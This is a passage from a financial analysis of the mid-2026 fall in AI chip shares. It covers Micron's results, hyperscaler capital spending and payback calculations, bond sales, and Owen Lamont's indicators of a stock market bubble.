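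Janasiewicz did not consider a technical fall harmless, and warned that the crowding in popular shares could lead to "a nasty unwind". Jonathan Krinsky, chief market technician at the brokerage BTIG, expected chip shares to lose another 10% to 15%, whether or not they bounced first.

### Micron's results of 24 June

Micron was due to report quarterly results after the market closed on Wednesday 24 June, giving investors a chance to check their worries about demand against actual sales. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, thought some investors had sold on Tuesday just to avoid the risk of holding the shares when the results came out. Micron's shares fell another 1.3% on Wednesday before the announcement.

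| | Quarter to late May 2025 | Quarter to late May 2026 | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $9.30 billion | $41.46 billion | $50 billion, give or take $1 billion |
| Gross margin | 37.7% | 84.6% | About 86% |

These figures come from Micron (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips. Analysts had expected revenue of $35.85 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Micron's Q3 surges, outlook raised for Q4* (2026), so Micron beat their forecast by 16%. That was a far bigger surprise than Broadcom's forecast at the start of the month, which had fallen short by 2% to 7%.

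Micron's results also supported the reason Chosun Biz had given for SK Hynix's decision. Micron's gross margin was 87% in the unit that sells memory for phones and personal computers, and 83% in the unit that serves large cloud companies and includes its HBM. Micron was shipping HBM4 in large volumes for its main customer's system. So a memory maker could sensibly turn towards ordinary DRAM while demand for AI memory was still very strong.

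Still, the accounts show how much Micron depended on high prices. Its revenue was almost four and a half times as large as a year earlier, but the cost of the goods it sold had risen by only about 10%, from $5.8 billion to $6.4 billion. Micron can't have made anywhere near four times as many chips, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices. If it had sold the same chips at half the price, its revenue would have been $20.7 billion and its gross profit would have been 59% lower, at $14.3 billion instead of $35.1 billion. Even at half the price, DRAM would have cost several times what it had a year earlier.

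This limits what one good quarter could prove. It showed that customers had been desperate for memory in the spring, which few people had doubted, but investors were worried about 2027 and later. Micron responded by predicting that supply would stay tight beyond 2027, and with multi-year agreements in which customers commit to buying its chips. FN2, which publishes automated summaries of company results, counts 16 such agreements backed by $22 billion in cash deposits. A deposit is much better evidence of demand than a forecast because the customer could lose the money, though $22 billion is less than half of what Micron expected to sell in the next quarter.

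Micron's shares surged after the announcement, according to FXStreet's *Micron serves up huge beat in fiscal Q3* (2026). Other chip shares rose on Thursday, but those of many hyperscalers did not. Briefing.com's *Tech sector back under pressure as demand destruction worries circulate* attributes both reactions to Micron's high prices, which are a cost for the companies that build data centres.

By Friday 26 June, investors' worry had shifted to "demand destruction", in which prices climb so high that customers buy less, and to the risk that memory makers would build too many factories. Good results are less able to disprove these fears, because higher memory prices make them more plausible. Micron planned to spend about $27 billion on factories and equipment in its 2026 financial year, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. ABC News' *Asian shares are mixed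 as tech stocks fall* reported that the Nikkei lost 4.2% on Friday and the Taiex 3.6%. The Nasdaq fell 4.6% over the week, according to Tiger Brokers' *Tech Stocks Just Had One of Their Worst Weeks in a Year*.

### What later figures showed about demand

Demand for AI chips held up in the months that followed. In July ASML raised its forecasts for 2026, and its shares rose 6%, according to Reuters' *European shares subdued as Mideast tensions outweigh ASML's strong forecast*. But chipmakers buy ASML's machines to expand production, so people who feared a later glut could also cite the higher forecasts as evidence.

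In June investors had worried about HBM because ordinary DRAM looked like the better business. By early August, after SK Hynix published its results, analysts had raised their estimates of its HBM revenue for the third quarter by 6.2% and lowered their estimates of its DRAM revenue by 1.3%, according to S&P Global (2026). Broadcom's next quarterly forecast for AI chip sales was about a third higher than the one that disappointed investors in June, which also suggests that customers had not cut back.

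Investors who were confident in demand on 23 June were right, but anyone who bought the chip index at that day's close would have lost about 16% by the end of July, slightly more than Krinsky had predicted. The index was then 23% below its record of 22 June, even after gaining 8.3% in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Analysts' profit forecasts for chip and memory companies kept rising, and by the time Natixis Investment Managers reviewed the fall, they were up more than 70% since the start of the year. Garrett Melson, a strategist there, thought profits might stay high but grow more slowly. If investors had paid for very fast growth to continue, that slowdown would be enough to lower share prices.

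## Whether AI spending by the hyperscalers would pay

How long the hyperscalers keep buying chips depends on whether their data centres earn a decent return. By June they were putting nearly all the cash from their businesses into new capacity and borrowing heavily as well. It was still unclear whether AI would earn enough of that money back.

### How much the companies were spending

On 1 June David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management cited estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending would rise 78% in 2026, from $416 billion to $739 billion, Lichtenberg reported. Most of this spending goes on data centres and the chips in them. Based on figures for individual companies, the totals seem to cover Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft but not Oracle.

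| Company | Capital spending in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | About $92 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | About $70 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | About $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | About $411 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2026 forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's 2025 figure comes from CNBC, as cited by AskFuzz (2026), and Alphabet's is the middle of a range that Quartz reported late that year. The 2025 figures for Meta and Microsoft are calculated from planned increases. Meta expected a rise of 79% to about $125 billion, according to LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, and Microsoft expected a rise of 61% to $190 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

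The 2025 total is within about 1% of Kelly's, and the middle of the 2026 range is 78% higher. Kelly's estimate therefore remained fairly accurate, although the companies changed their plans. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $20 billion after June, while Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion and Alphabet by $15 billion.

Prof G Media puts the totals including Oracle at $449 billion for 2025 and $805 billion for 2026. The extra $33 billion in 2025 is plausible for Oracle, which spent about $21 billion in the year to May 2025 and $55.7 billion in the following year, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* used the five companies' official filings and found nearly $500 billion for 2025. It also counted new finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Kelly's totals are therefore on the low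 side, but the growth rate is almost the same with Oracle included.

According to Prof G Media, the five companies spent 33% of their operating cash flow on capital projects in 2023 and were on course to spend 93% in 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it buys long-lived assets. Hyperscalers sold $121 billion of bonds in 2025, and J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* forecast $250 billion for 2026. Some were also selling shares, including $80 billion by Alphabet and $20 billion by Oracle. Most could afford to borrow. The four largest held about $430 billion in cash and securities at the end of March, and hyperscalers' debts were small relative to their earnings.

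Reported profits showed little of the strain, because a company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it and subtracts one year's share, called depreciation, from each year's profit. In the year to May 2026 Oracle charged $7.6 billion of depreciation, about a seventh of what it spent on new assets, and the rest of that spending will come out of later profits. It could therefore report a 36% rise in net profit, to $17.0 billion, while its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion, according to Oracle (2026).

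### Covello and Lee at Goldman Sachs

On 2 June, three days before the first sell-off, Goldman Sachs published *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast in which two senior colleagues discussed whether this spending would pay. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, said that returns were further off than when he first questioned them in 2024. He said that AI had improved enormously, but that many companies were losing more money on it than they had two years earlier.

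Covello thought companies were spending because each feared that a rival would find a profitable use for AI first. Nearly all the profit was going to chipmakers. In the 16 years he covered chip shares, chipmakers had done well when their customers did, but now they were profiting at their customers' expense. He did not think this could last, because the customers would either start to make money from AI or buy fewer chips.

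Covello's timing had been poor. In 2024 he expected hyperscalers to cut spending if their shares lagged the market for long. The shares did lag, but the companies spent more. He had also given AI 18 months to two years to show returns, and the podcast's host, Allison Nathan, pointed out that he was now talking about another two years. Extending the deadline makes his argument hard to test. Covello made a similar complaint about the optimists, who he said could not keep saying forever that it was still early.

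Covello now preferred hyperscalers' shares to chipmakers'. He expected chip shares to do better only if things stayed as they were. If businesses began to profit from AI, investors would stop doubting the hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers trimmed their spending, they would keep more cash and chipmakers would lose orders. The market on 23 June looked a little like the second case, with chip shares plunging while Microsoft and Amazon rose, although Alphabet fell. Ananthu C U (2026), in *Dow slips 45 points as tech sell-off deepens*, listed debt-funded spending among investors' worries.

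George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, was much more optimistic about AI but agreed that a sufficient return would be hard to achieve. He expected total spending of $7 trillion to $8 trillion. investingLive (2026) reported a similar Goldman estimate of $7.6 trillion over five years for data centres, power and computing. Lee said that all the existing profits AI companies could take from other industries would not add up to a sufficient return, so AI would have to create substantial new economic activity. He thought earlier technologies had done this, and that large companies just needed more time to adapt.

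Lee also raised the problem that a company that cuts its costs with AI may gain very little if its competitors do the same and they all lower their prices. Consumers would then get most of the benefit. If Lee is right, the hyperscalers could be paid even if most businesses fail Covello's test, which was whether they "make or save money implementing AI". A company that gains nothing from AI may still have to buy it to avoid doing even worse. Competition could also hurt the hyperscalers, though, if it forced them to lower their own prices.

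### How much revenue one year's spending needs

A rough calculation gives an idea of how high the bar is. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year on the $739 billion of spending in 2026, and that:

- 65% of the money buys servers and network equipment and 35% buys data centres, which was Alphabet's split in the third quarter of 2026, as Fitzgerald reports
- servers last six years, which is Alphabet's usual assumption, and data centres last 20
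- half of the revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before the cost of the equipment
- revenue starts at once and stays the same every year.

The cash needed each year to repay an investment over n years, with a return of r, is:

yearly cash = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Servers: $480 billion over 6 years at 10% = $110.3 billion a year

Data centres: $259 billion over 20 years at 10% = $30.4 billion a year

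Together they need $140.7 billion a year. Running costs take half of revenue, so the hyperscalers need about $281 billion of new revenue a year. If servers last only three years, the servers' part rises to $193 billion a year and the revenue needed rises to $447 billion, 59% more. The table shows the results with other margins.

| Share of revenue left after running costs | Revenue needed if servers last six years | Revenue needed if servers last three years |
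|---|---|---|
| 60% | $234 billion a year | $373 billion a year |
| 50% | $281 billion a year | $447 billion a year |
| 40% | $352 billion a year | $559 billion a year |

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), a rate of about $670 billion a year. To pay off, one year's capital spending would need to bring in new revenue equal to about two fifths of the entire market, or two thirds if servers last three years. The next year's spending would need more on top of that.

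This overstates what the cloud business has to earn. About a third of Amazon's capital spending in that quarter was for other parts of the company, and Meta expects to earn much of its return from advertising. But new data centres take time to fill, and every year without revenue raises the amount they must earn later.

Chips usually still work after three years, but newer ones may do so much more with the same electricity that customers won't pay much to use the old ones. So far old chips have kept their value. Oracle reported in September that customers were using 97.9% of its AI processors and that it had renewed or resold capacity at prices 20% higher than before, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*. But those figures come from a shortage, when even old chips are in demand, so they are weak evidence of what a three-year-old chip would earn if new ones were plentiful.

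Prof G Media reported that global AI sales in the first quarter were only just higher than depreciation. If companies had to spread the cost of servers over three years instead of six, the yearly depreciation charge would double, and AI sales would probably no longer cover it.

Oracle's plans show how little room for error there may be. Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* expected Oracle's investment of $90 billion to $95 billion in the year to May 2027 to bring in just over $30 billion a year in revenue once the new capacity was fully in use. With the same assumptions about equipment and a 10% return, Oracle would need to keep about 59% of that revenue after running costs. If its servers lasted three years, it would need to keep 93%, which is hardly realistic. But customers were due to pay $20 billion to $25 billion of the investment in advance,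 so they carried some of the risk.

### Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon's bonds

Microsoft's shares fell 17% in June, their worst month since December 2000, erasing more than $570 billion in market value, according to LDaily's *Microsoft Shares Suffer Their Worst Month in 25 Years* (2026). Near the end of the month, the shares traded at 19 times forecast profit, below the S&P 500's ratio of 20 and their own ten-year average of 27, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

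Investors worried about Microsoft's spending and also feared that AI would make Word and Excel obsolete. Jack Ablin of Cresset Wealth Advisors, which owned Microsoft shares, thought both worries were hurting the stock. For the industry as a whole, the second worry makes the first less serious, because people who replace Word with AI are probably paying somebody for the AI, and that helps to pay for data centres. Microsoft could still lose on both counts if the money went to a rival. Brad Reback, an analyst at Stifel, thought profit forecasts were much too high because spending on new equipment was already lowering margins at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

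Oracle's fall is better evidence that investors disliked the spending itself. On 10 June the company reported higher sales and profit than analysts had expected, yet its shares lost about 11%. It had spent $16.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter, more than expected, according to Axios' *Oracle's data center spending worries investors* (2026). It also planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders over the next year, after raising $48 billion in the year just ended. Morningstar lowered its estimate of the shares' value by 6%, slightly more than half the fall in their price, mainly because of the higher spending. Prof G Media put the fall in Oracle's shares at 30% by the end of June, though it is unclear whether that was for the month or a longer period.

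Investors distinguished between the hyperscalers. Alphabet's shares outperformed Meta's by 125 percentage points over the year to 8 June, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which thought investors had become more selective about which companies to reward for spending more.

There was a milder warning sign in the bond market. On 7 July Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds and offered 18 to 21 basis points (about 0.2 percentage points) of extra yield on the longest ones, according to Gerut's *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield to lure in buyers* (2026). In March Amazon had paid an average premium of about 10 basis points over its existing bonds, according to The Star's *Amazon’s mega bond sale is cheap* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, the premium had roughly doubled.

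The cost was trivial for Amazon, since an extra 0.2 points on the full $25 billion would come to $50 million a year and the company planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Investor demand for the bonds was more informative. Orders peaked at $62 billion, about half of what a $37 billion sale had attracted in March, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that orders fell to about $41 billion when the banks lowered the yield on offer. About a third of the orders had evidently depended on the higher yield.

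The 40-year bond paid 1.25 percentage points more than US government debt. Amazon's earlier 40-year bond had paid about 0.85 points more, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years*. Most of that increase seems to have come before the summer, because a 50-year bond sold in March already paid 1.3 points more than government debt (Treasury & Risk, 2026). Bank of America wrote that investors were "pushing back" but did not consider the resistance very significant.

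Bond prices were unlikely to show clearly whether investors expected AI spending to be profitable. Amazon could probably repay its debts from its retail business and older cloud services even if the new data centres earned very little, and shareholders would bear most of the loss.

### Cloud growth, order backlogs and the AI labs

JPMorgan argued in its midyear outlook, published on 24 June, that the hyperscalers were profitable and that debt markets were coping (Estrada, 2026, *What bubble?*). According to Fortune, the bank expected their operating cash flow to exceed $900 billion by 2027. But it also expected more than $1.1 trillion of capital spending that year, so the companies might need another $200 billion or so from investors. Their overall profits also show very little about the returns on AI, because so much of their revenue comes from advertising and office software.

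Cloud revenue is better evidence. It grew by an average of 44% across the large providers in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, and more than 70% of the data centre capacity under construction already had tenants. Google Cloud's growth rose from 63% in the first quarter, according to Capital Brief, to 82% in the second, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, and 103% in the third. That acceleration is hard to explain unless customers badly wanted more computing.

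Microsoft's figures can be used to check the payback calculation. In the third quarter, Azure's revenue had grown by 48% to an annual rate of $133 billion, an increase of about $43 billion. On the assumptions above, Microsoft would need about $45 billion of new yearly revenue to pay back its $118 billion of capital spending in 2025 if servers lasted six years, and $71 billion if they lasted three. Azure's growth was therefore nearly enough with six-year servers but well short with three-year ones. The comparison is rough because some of Azure's growth would have happened without AI, some of the spending replaced old equipment, and Microsoft also earns AI revenue outside Azure.

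Hyperscalers could also point to their backlogs of signed but undelivered orders. Google Cloud's was $514 billion in the second quarter. Oracle's reached $638 billion at the end of May, more than four times as much as a year before. But Parameter attributes over half of Oracle's backlog to one contract with OpenAI, whose value depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. Oracle had reduced the risk by getting customers to prepay for chips or supply their own, which commits them more firmly than a signed contract alone. That hardware came to $75 billion, about an eighth of the backlog.

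Much therefore depends on OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy huge amounts of computing to train AI models and run them for customers. Their sales were growing extremely fast. Lee had found that the announced revenue of the independent AI labs reached in about three years a level that took the early cloud industry 15 to 17 years. Even Covello called them the fastest-growing companies by revenue in the history of corporate America.

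In a blog post that Lichtenberg quotes, Benjamin Horne, a software engineer who considered AI a bubble, objected that the labs were selling tokens at a heavy discount, below cost, to win customers, and that much of the demand would disappear if users had to pay the full cost of the computing. This could be true even though the labs' revenue is real, because someone who pays $20 for a service that costs $40 to provide might not pay $40.

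The hyperscalers get paid as long as somebody covers the labs' losses. Oracle's revenue is the same whether OpenAI pays for computing with money from investors or from customers. Part of the growth in cloud revenue may therefore reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI, which makes the growth weaker evidence that the enthusiasm is justified. How large that part is depends on the size of the discounts.

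The best argument against Horne is that costs are falling. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the labs can make similar gains, prices that lose money now could soon be profitable, unless competition pushes prices down as fast as costs fall.

Businesses surveyed by the Atlanta Federal Reserve in May also planned to raise their AI spending by about 50% in 2026, to roughly $2,000 per employee, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. Uber had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding by April. That shows how much its engineers wanted the tools, but a company facing bills that large also has a reason to ration them. Only a small minority of businesses could identify specific gains in profit, so Covello's test was still far from met.

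### The third-quarter results of 2026

By the autumn the spending had used up much of the hyperscalers' spare cash. In July Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since its 2004 share offering, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026). Interactive Brokers reported that Meta's free cash flow fell 91% to $784 million and its shares lost roughly 9%. In the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Together with Microsoft, they spent more than $210 billion on capital projects, 84% more than a year before. The four companies' free cash flow over the previous 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count.

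According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI boom* (Chittum, 2026), Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on Thursday 29 October, the worst trading day in the company's history, wiping out about $500 billion of market value. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, but total revenue and profit were lower than expected. Search revenue grew by 12%, below the 15% analysts had forecast, and some investors feared that AI was replacing ordinary searches. Search advertising had been helping to pay for the data centres, so its slower growth made the spending harder to afford.

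Amazon's shares dropped about 7% after its results that evening. Its free cash flow had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and its revenue and profit missed forecasts. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, thought the cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results on Wednesday. Azure was growing quickly, and cash flow was well above expectations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) presented both as new evidence that AI spending was paying off. That reading is a little generous, because late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers helped keep Microsoft's capital spending to $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted. Late deliveries improve cash flow for a quarter, but Microsoft will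 presumably have to pay for the capacity when it arrives.

In September, Oracle (2026) reported that its cloud infrastructure revenue was up 121% and its operating cash flow had nearly tripled to $23 billion, though some of that cash came from customers' prepayments. Free cash flow was still minus $5 billion. Oracle had also completed its $20 billion share sale, which reduced existing shareholders' stake in the company.

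Current spending does not include much of what the companies had promised to buy. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, as well as $152 billion of leases that had not yet started and other obligations. The purchase commitments exceeded the $514 billion of orders in Google Cloud's backlog three months earlier. They cover several years and include energy and goods for resale, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. But the commitments would make it harder for Alphabet to cut spending quickly if demand weakened.

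These figures exclude the increases planned for 2027. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more", Alphabet expected a significant rise, and Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend $1 trillion between them. Under the same assumptions, a 10% return on that sum would require another $381 billion of yearly revenue if servers last six years, or $605 billion if they last three.

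## Owen Lamont's move from "no bubble" to alarm

Alphabet and Oracle paid for some of their data centres by selling new shares. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and former finance professor at the University of Chicago, considers a surge in such sales the most reliable sign of a bubble. At the start of 2026 he argued that US shares were not in a bubble, mainly because companies were buying back more shares than they sold. By June he was comparing 2026 with 1999, and in November he put the chance that a bubble had already formed at 70%.

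### The four signs

Lamont's *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, from January 2026, defines a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads people to speculate in an "obviously overvalued asset". If hyperscalers built data centres that nobody needs, Lamont would call that overbuilding, but not a stock market bubble unless share prices were also clearly too high. He looks for four signs of a bubble, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse".

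| Sign | What Lamont looks for | His verdict for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Prices that are unreasonably high by historical norms and expert opinion | Plausibly present |
| Bubble beliefs | Unusually many people who say prices are too high but will probably rise further | Present |
| Issuance | Unusually heavy sales of new shares and few buybacks | Not present |
| Inflows | Unusually many new investors | Present |

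The second sign is that investors who think shares are overpriced hold on to them instead of selling, because they expect to sell later at an even higher price. Lamont cites a Yale survey from October 2024 in which most individual investors thought the market was overvalued and most also thought it would keep rising. The answers had been similar in April 2000.

As evidence of inflows, Lamont cited increased trading by small investors and net purchases by foreigners, which came to about 1% of all US shares over the previous year. The evidence of overvaluation was weaker. Shares were expensive relative to profits, but by two estimates they were still expected to return 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points a year more than government bonds. By the same estimates, the gap was zero or negative at the peak of the dot-com boom.

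Lamont saw three of the four signs of a bubble but did not conclude that there was one. He gave more weight to overvaluation and issuance, because they are easier to measure and to compare with the past, and he judged overvaluation a weak yes and issuance a firm no. "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet," he said in Lichtenberg's *‘We’re not in a bubble yet’* (2026), a Fortune interview published on 1 February. He suggested watching whether SpaceX would go public and set off a wave of imitators.

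### Why Lamont watches share sales

In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, Lamont prefers to look at what executives do, because they nearly always say that their company's shares are cheap. A company should buy back its shares when it thinks they are too cheap and sell more when it thinks they are too expensive. Lamont calls companies the "smart money" because executives know their businesses better than most investors do.

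Some historical evidence supports him. *Bubble Watch, Part 2* counts more than 190 new companies in Britain during the South Sea Bubble of 1720, only four of which survived, and more than 400 initial public offerings (IPOs) in the United States in 1999. Lamont knows of no case of outrageously high share prices without a wave of new shares, at least in markets where companies were free to issue them.

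Lamont also thinks new shares help to end bubbles. Optimists have only so much money, and once companies have sold them enough shares, prices fall. Short sellers could in theory have the same effect, since they also increase the number of shares on offer, but a rising price can ruin them first. Someone who bet against Cisco in 1999 could have lost everything when its price doubled, whereas Cisco's managers could have sold new shares just as early without that risk.

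To measure issuance, Lamont compares the market's value at the end of a month with what price changes alone would have produced:

net issuance = value at end of month − value at start × (1 + price return)

If all US shares are worth $60 trillion and their prices rise by 2%, they would be worth $61.2 trillion without any new shares. If they are instead worth $61.5 trillion, companies have added $300 billion of shares. Lamont adds up 12 months of these figures and divides by the market's total value. The result was −0.9% in late 2025, compared with 5% in March 2000. But it can change fast, since it was still slightly negative in March 1999, a year before it reached 5%.

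Heavy share issuance is hard to interpret because companies also sell shares when they need cash. In June, Ma (2026) reported the opposing view in *The hottest debate on Wall Street right now*, that companies tend to sell shares when profits are growing well and investors are eager to buy, so heavy issuance need not signal a fall. But investors are also eager to buy in a bubble, and profits were growing well in 1999, so the objection makes the sign ambiguous but doesn't show that it is wrong.

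### The SpaceX listing and the filings by OpenAI and Anthropic

SpaceX began trading on 12 June after raising $75 billion, a record for an IPO. It had sold less than 5% of its shares, compared with the usual 15% to 20%, and the price rose 19% on the first day, according to 董's article *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially for IPOs.

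Lamont's formula counts a newly listed company at its full market value, because all of its shares have entered the public market even if insiders still hold most of them. SpaceX's target value of $1.75 trillion was about 2.7% of a US market that Lamont had estimated at roughly $65 trillion. The listing alone was enough to raise the formula's result from −0.9% to nearly +2%. But investors had to provide only $75 billion in June, about 4% of SpaceX's full value. The remaining shares could push prices down later, when insiders were free to sell.

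One listing is also weak evidence of what executives in general think. Lamont's *Four scenarios for the SpaceX IPO* cites a Financial Times report that Elon Musk was personally driving the terms, which the underwriting banks would normally set after talking to buyers. SpaceX also had an obvious use for the money. At its first-quarter spending rate, its cash would last only two to three years after the IPO, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026).

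In January Lamont had described what a full-blown AI bubble might look like. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would all go public, at least one company would list every business day, the Magnificent Seven would sell $1 trillion of new shares, and the Shiller ratio would reach 80. Much of this had not happened by mid-June. One of the three companies had gone public and the other two had filed to. Prof G Media counted nearly 70 IPOs so far that year, about three a week, and the Shiller ratio was around 41.

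Others expected the new shares to matter less. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *SpaceX Goes Public + What IPOs Tell Us About Capital Markets*, Rebecca Patterson said buybacks would probably cancel out nearly all the new supply. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research reportedly studied about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years and found that the S&P 500 tended to do worse than usual in the 12 months after a large one. But the median gain was still 8%, and the index fell in only about a fifth of cases.

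Expert opinion, which counts towards Lamont's first sign, had also begun to shift. In January, Lamont knew of no respected financial economist who had recently said publicly that prices were obviously too high. When the Kent Clark Center polled finance professors about the SpaceX IPO, Viral Acharya of New York University said that the market felt like "absolute bubble" territory.

### The post of 3 June on profit forecasts

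On 3 June, the day Broadcom published its results, Lamont examined the forecasts that investors were using to justify high prices, in *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*. Analysts expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the next three to five years, more than the 18.6% they had expected at the peak of the dot-com boom. Lamont wrote that analysts had predicted average growth of 13% a year since 1985, but profits had grown by about 7%.

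These differences become very large when they compound. After five years, profits would reach the following multiples of today's:

| Yearly growth | Calculation | Profits after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2%, the forecast in May 2026 | 1.202⁵ | 2.5 times today's |
| 13%, the average forecast since 1985 | 1.13⁵ | 1.8 times today's |
| 7%, the average growth achieved | 1.07⁵ | 1.4 times today's |

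If profits grew at their usual rate, they would end up 44% lower than analysts expected. Share prices could still rise, because profits would be 1.4 times their starting level after five years, and at the same price-earnings ratio prices would be 40% higher. But investors would probably not keep paying the same ratio for slower growth. If the forward ratio fell from 21 to 15 over the five years, shareholders would have gained only dividends.

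Lamont admits that the 20.2% may be less representative than older figures because relatively few analysts still publish long-term forecasts. He also recalls thinking in 2016 that Tesla was absurdly overvalued, but the company grew fast enough over the next five years to justify its price. He accepts that the same could happen to the whole market by 2031, but calls the optimism "yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999".

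### Why high forecasts might predict low returns

The argument relies on research by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer. They found that when analysts expect unusually fast long-term growth, profits tend to disappoint and shares then return less than usual. They argue that after a run of good results, people expect too much growth and bid prices up, then lower their expectations when the growth doesn't come.

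*Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up written with Matthew O'Brien, returns to Shiller's finding that share prices swing much more than later dividends can justify. It calculates what the S&P 500 would have been worth if investors had believed the analysts. The calculation uses analysts' profit forecasts for the first two years, their long-term growth forecast up to year ten, and average historical growth after that, all discounted at a constant 8.75%. The resulting series accounts for the market's actual swings between the early 1980s and 2022.

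Cochrane had attributed the same swings to changes in the discount rate, r. Bordalo and colleagues keep r fixed and attribute the swings entirely to changes in expected growth, g, for which they have survey data. The data don't prove that r was constant, but if the forecasts had been rational, high ones would not have led to disappointment so predictably.

They found a similar pattern in companies' investment. When long-term forecasts are unusually high, investment grows faster over the following year and then drops back sharply about two years later. If that happened again, the optimism of 2026 would help fund data centres now but leave chipmakers with fewer orders around 2028. Bordalo and colleagues say they cannot prove that the beliefs cause the cycle. Their data on growth forecasts start only in December 1981 and so include very few booms as large as the one that ended in 2000.

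### Yardeni and the link between prices and forecasts

Ed Yardeni, who runs Yardeni Research, took the rising forecasts as good news. In May he raised his target for the S&P 500 and called the rally an "earnings-led meltup". He had never seen analysts raise their profit forecasts so quickly.

Yardeni had been more cautious than the analysts, though. Yardeni QuickTakes' *ROARING 2020s*, written during the Iran war, gives the analysts' forecasts for S&P 500 profits as $323.73 a share in 2026 and $377.94 in 2027. They expected growth of 19.3% in 2026 and 16.7% in 2027, compared with an average of 8.8% since 1993. Yardeni forecast $310 and $350, which implies growth of about 13% in 2027.

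Yardeni and Lamont could both be right, because they were looking at different periods. If profits grew by 19.3% in 2026 and 16.7% in 2027, as analysts forecast, they would be 39% higher after two years. Five years of growth at 7% a year, the historical average that Lamont warned about, would raise them by 40%. Profits could therefore meet the forecasts for both years, stay flat for the next three, and still grow at about the historical average over the five years. That is roughly what would happen if the memory shortage ended and chipmakers' margins fell while other companies kept growing.

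Thirukkonda and Roemer, two of Lamont's colleagues at Acadian, found in *Quick Take* that investors had been following the forecasts closely. In the first half of 2026, the industries with the fastest expected profit growth had produced the best returns. Expected growth explained more of the variation in returns between industries than at almost any time in nearly two decades. Links this strong had usually appeared only after profits had collapsed and begun to recover.

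This counts against the idea that people were buying anything connected with AI, since they had clearly preferred chipmakers to software companies. But it does little to settle the disagreement between Lamont and Yardeni. According to Bordalo and colleagues, prices follow forecasts during a bubble too, because the mistake is in the forecasts. Thirukkonda and Roemer treat the accuracy of the forecasts as a separate question.

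Analysts may also have raised their forecasts because prices had gone up. Lamont gives the example of South Korea, where share prices had tripled in a year while the forward price-earnings ratio fell, so profit forecasts must have more than tripled. Either good news about chips had raised both prices and forecasts, or prices had risen first and analysts had raised their forecasts to match. For the United States, Bordalo and colleagues found that past profit growth explains changes in long-term forecasts better than past share returns do. That makes the second explanation less likely in general, though their data end before the AI boom.

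Later in the summer Lamont described a more direct way for prices to raise profits. US accounting rules require companies to count gains on many of their unsold shares as part of reported profit. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, whose valuation roughly doubled in a February funding round. Amazon reported a first-quarter net profit of $30.3 billion after recording $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic, according to Acadian Asset Management's *Waiter, there’s a P in my E*.

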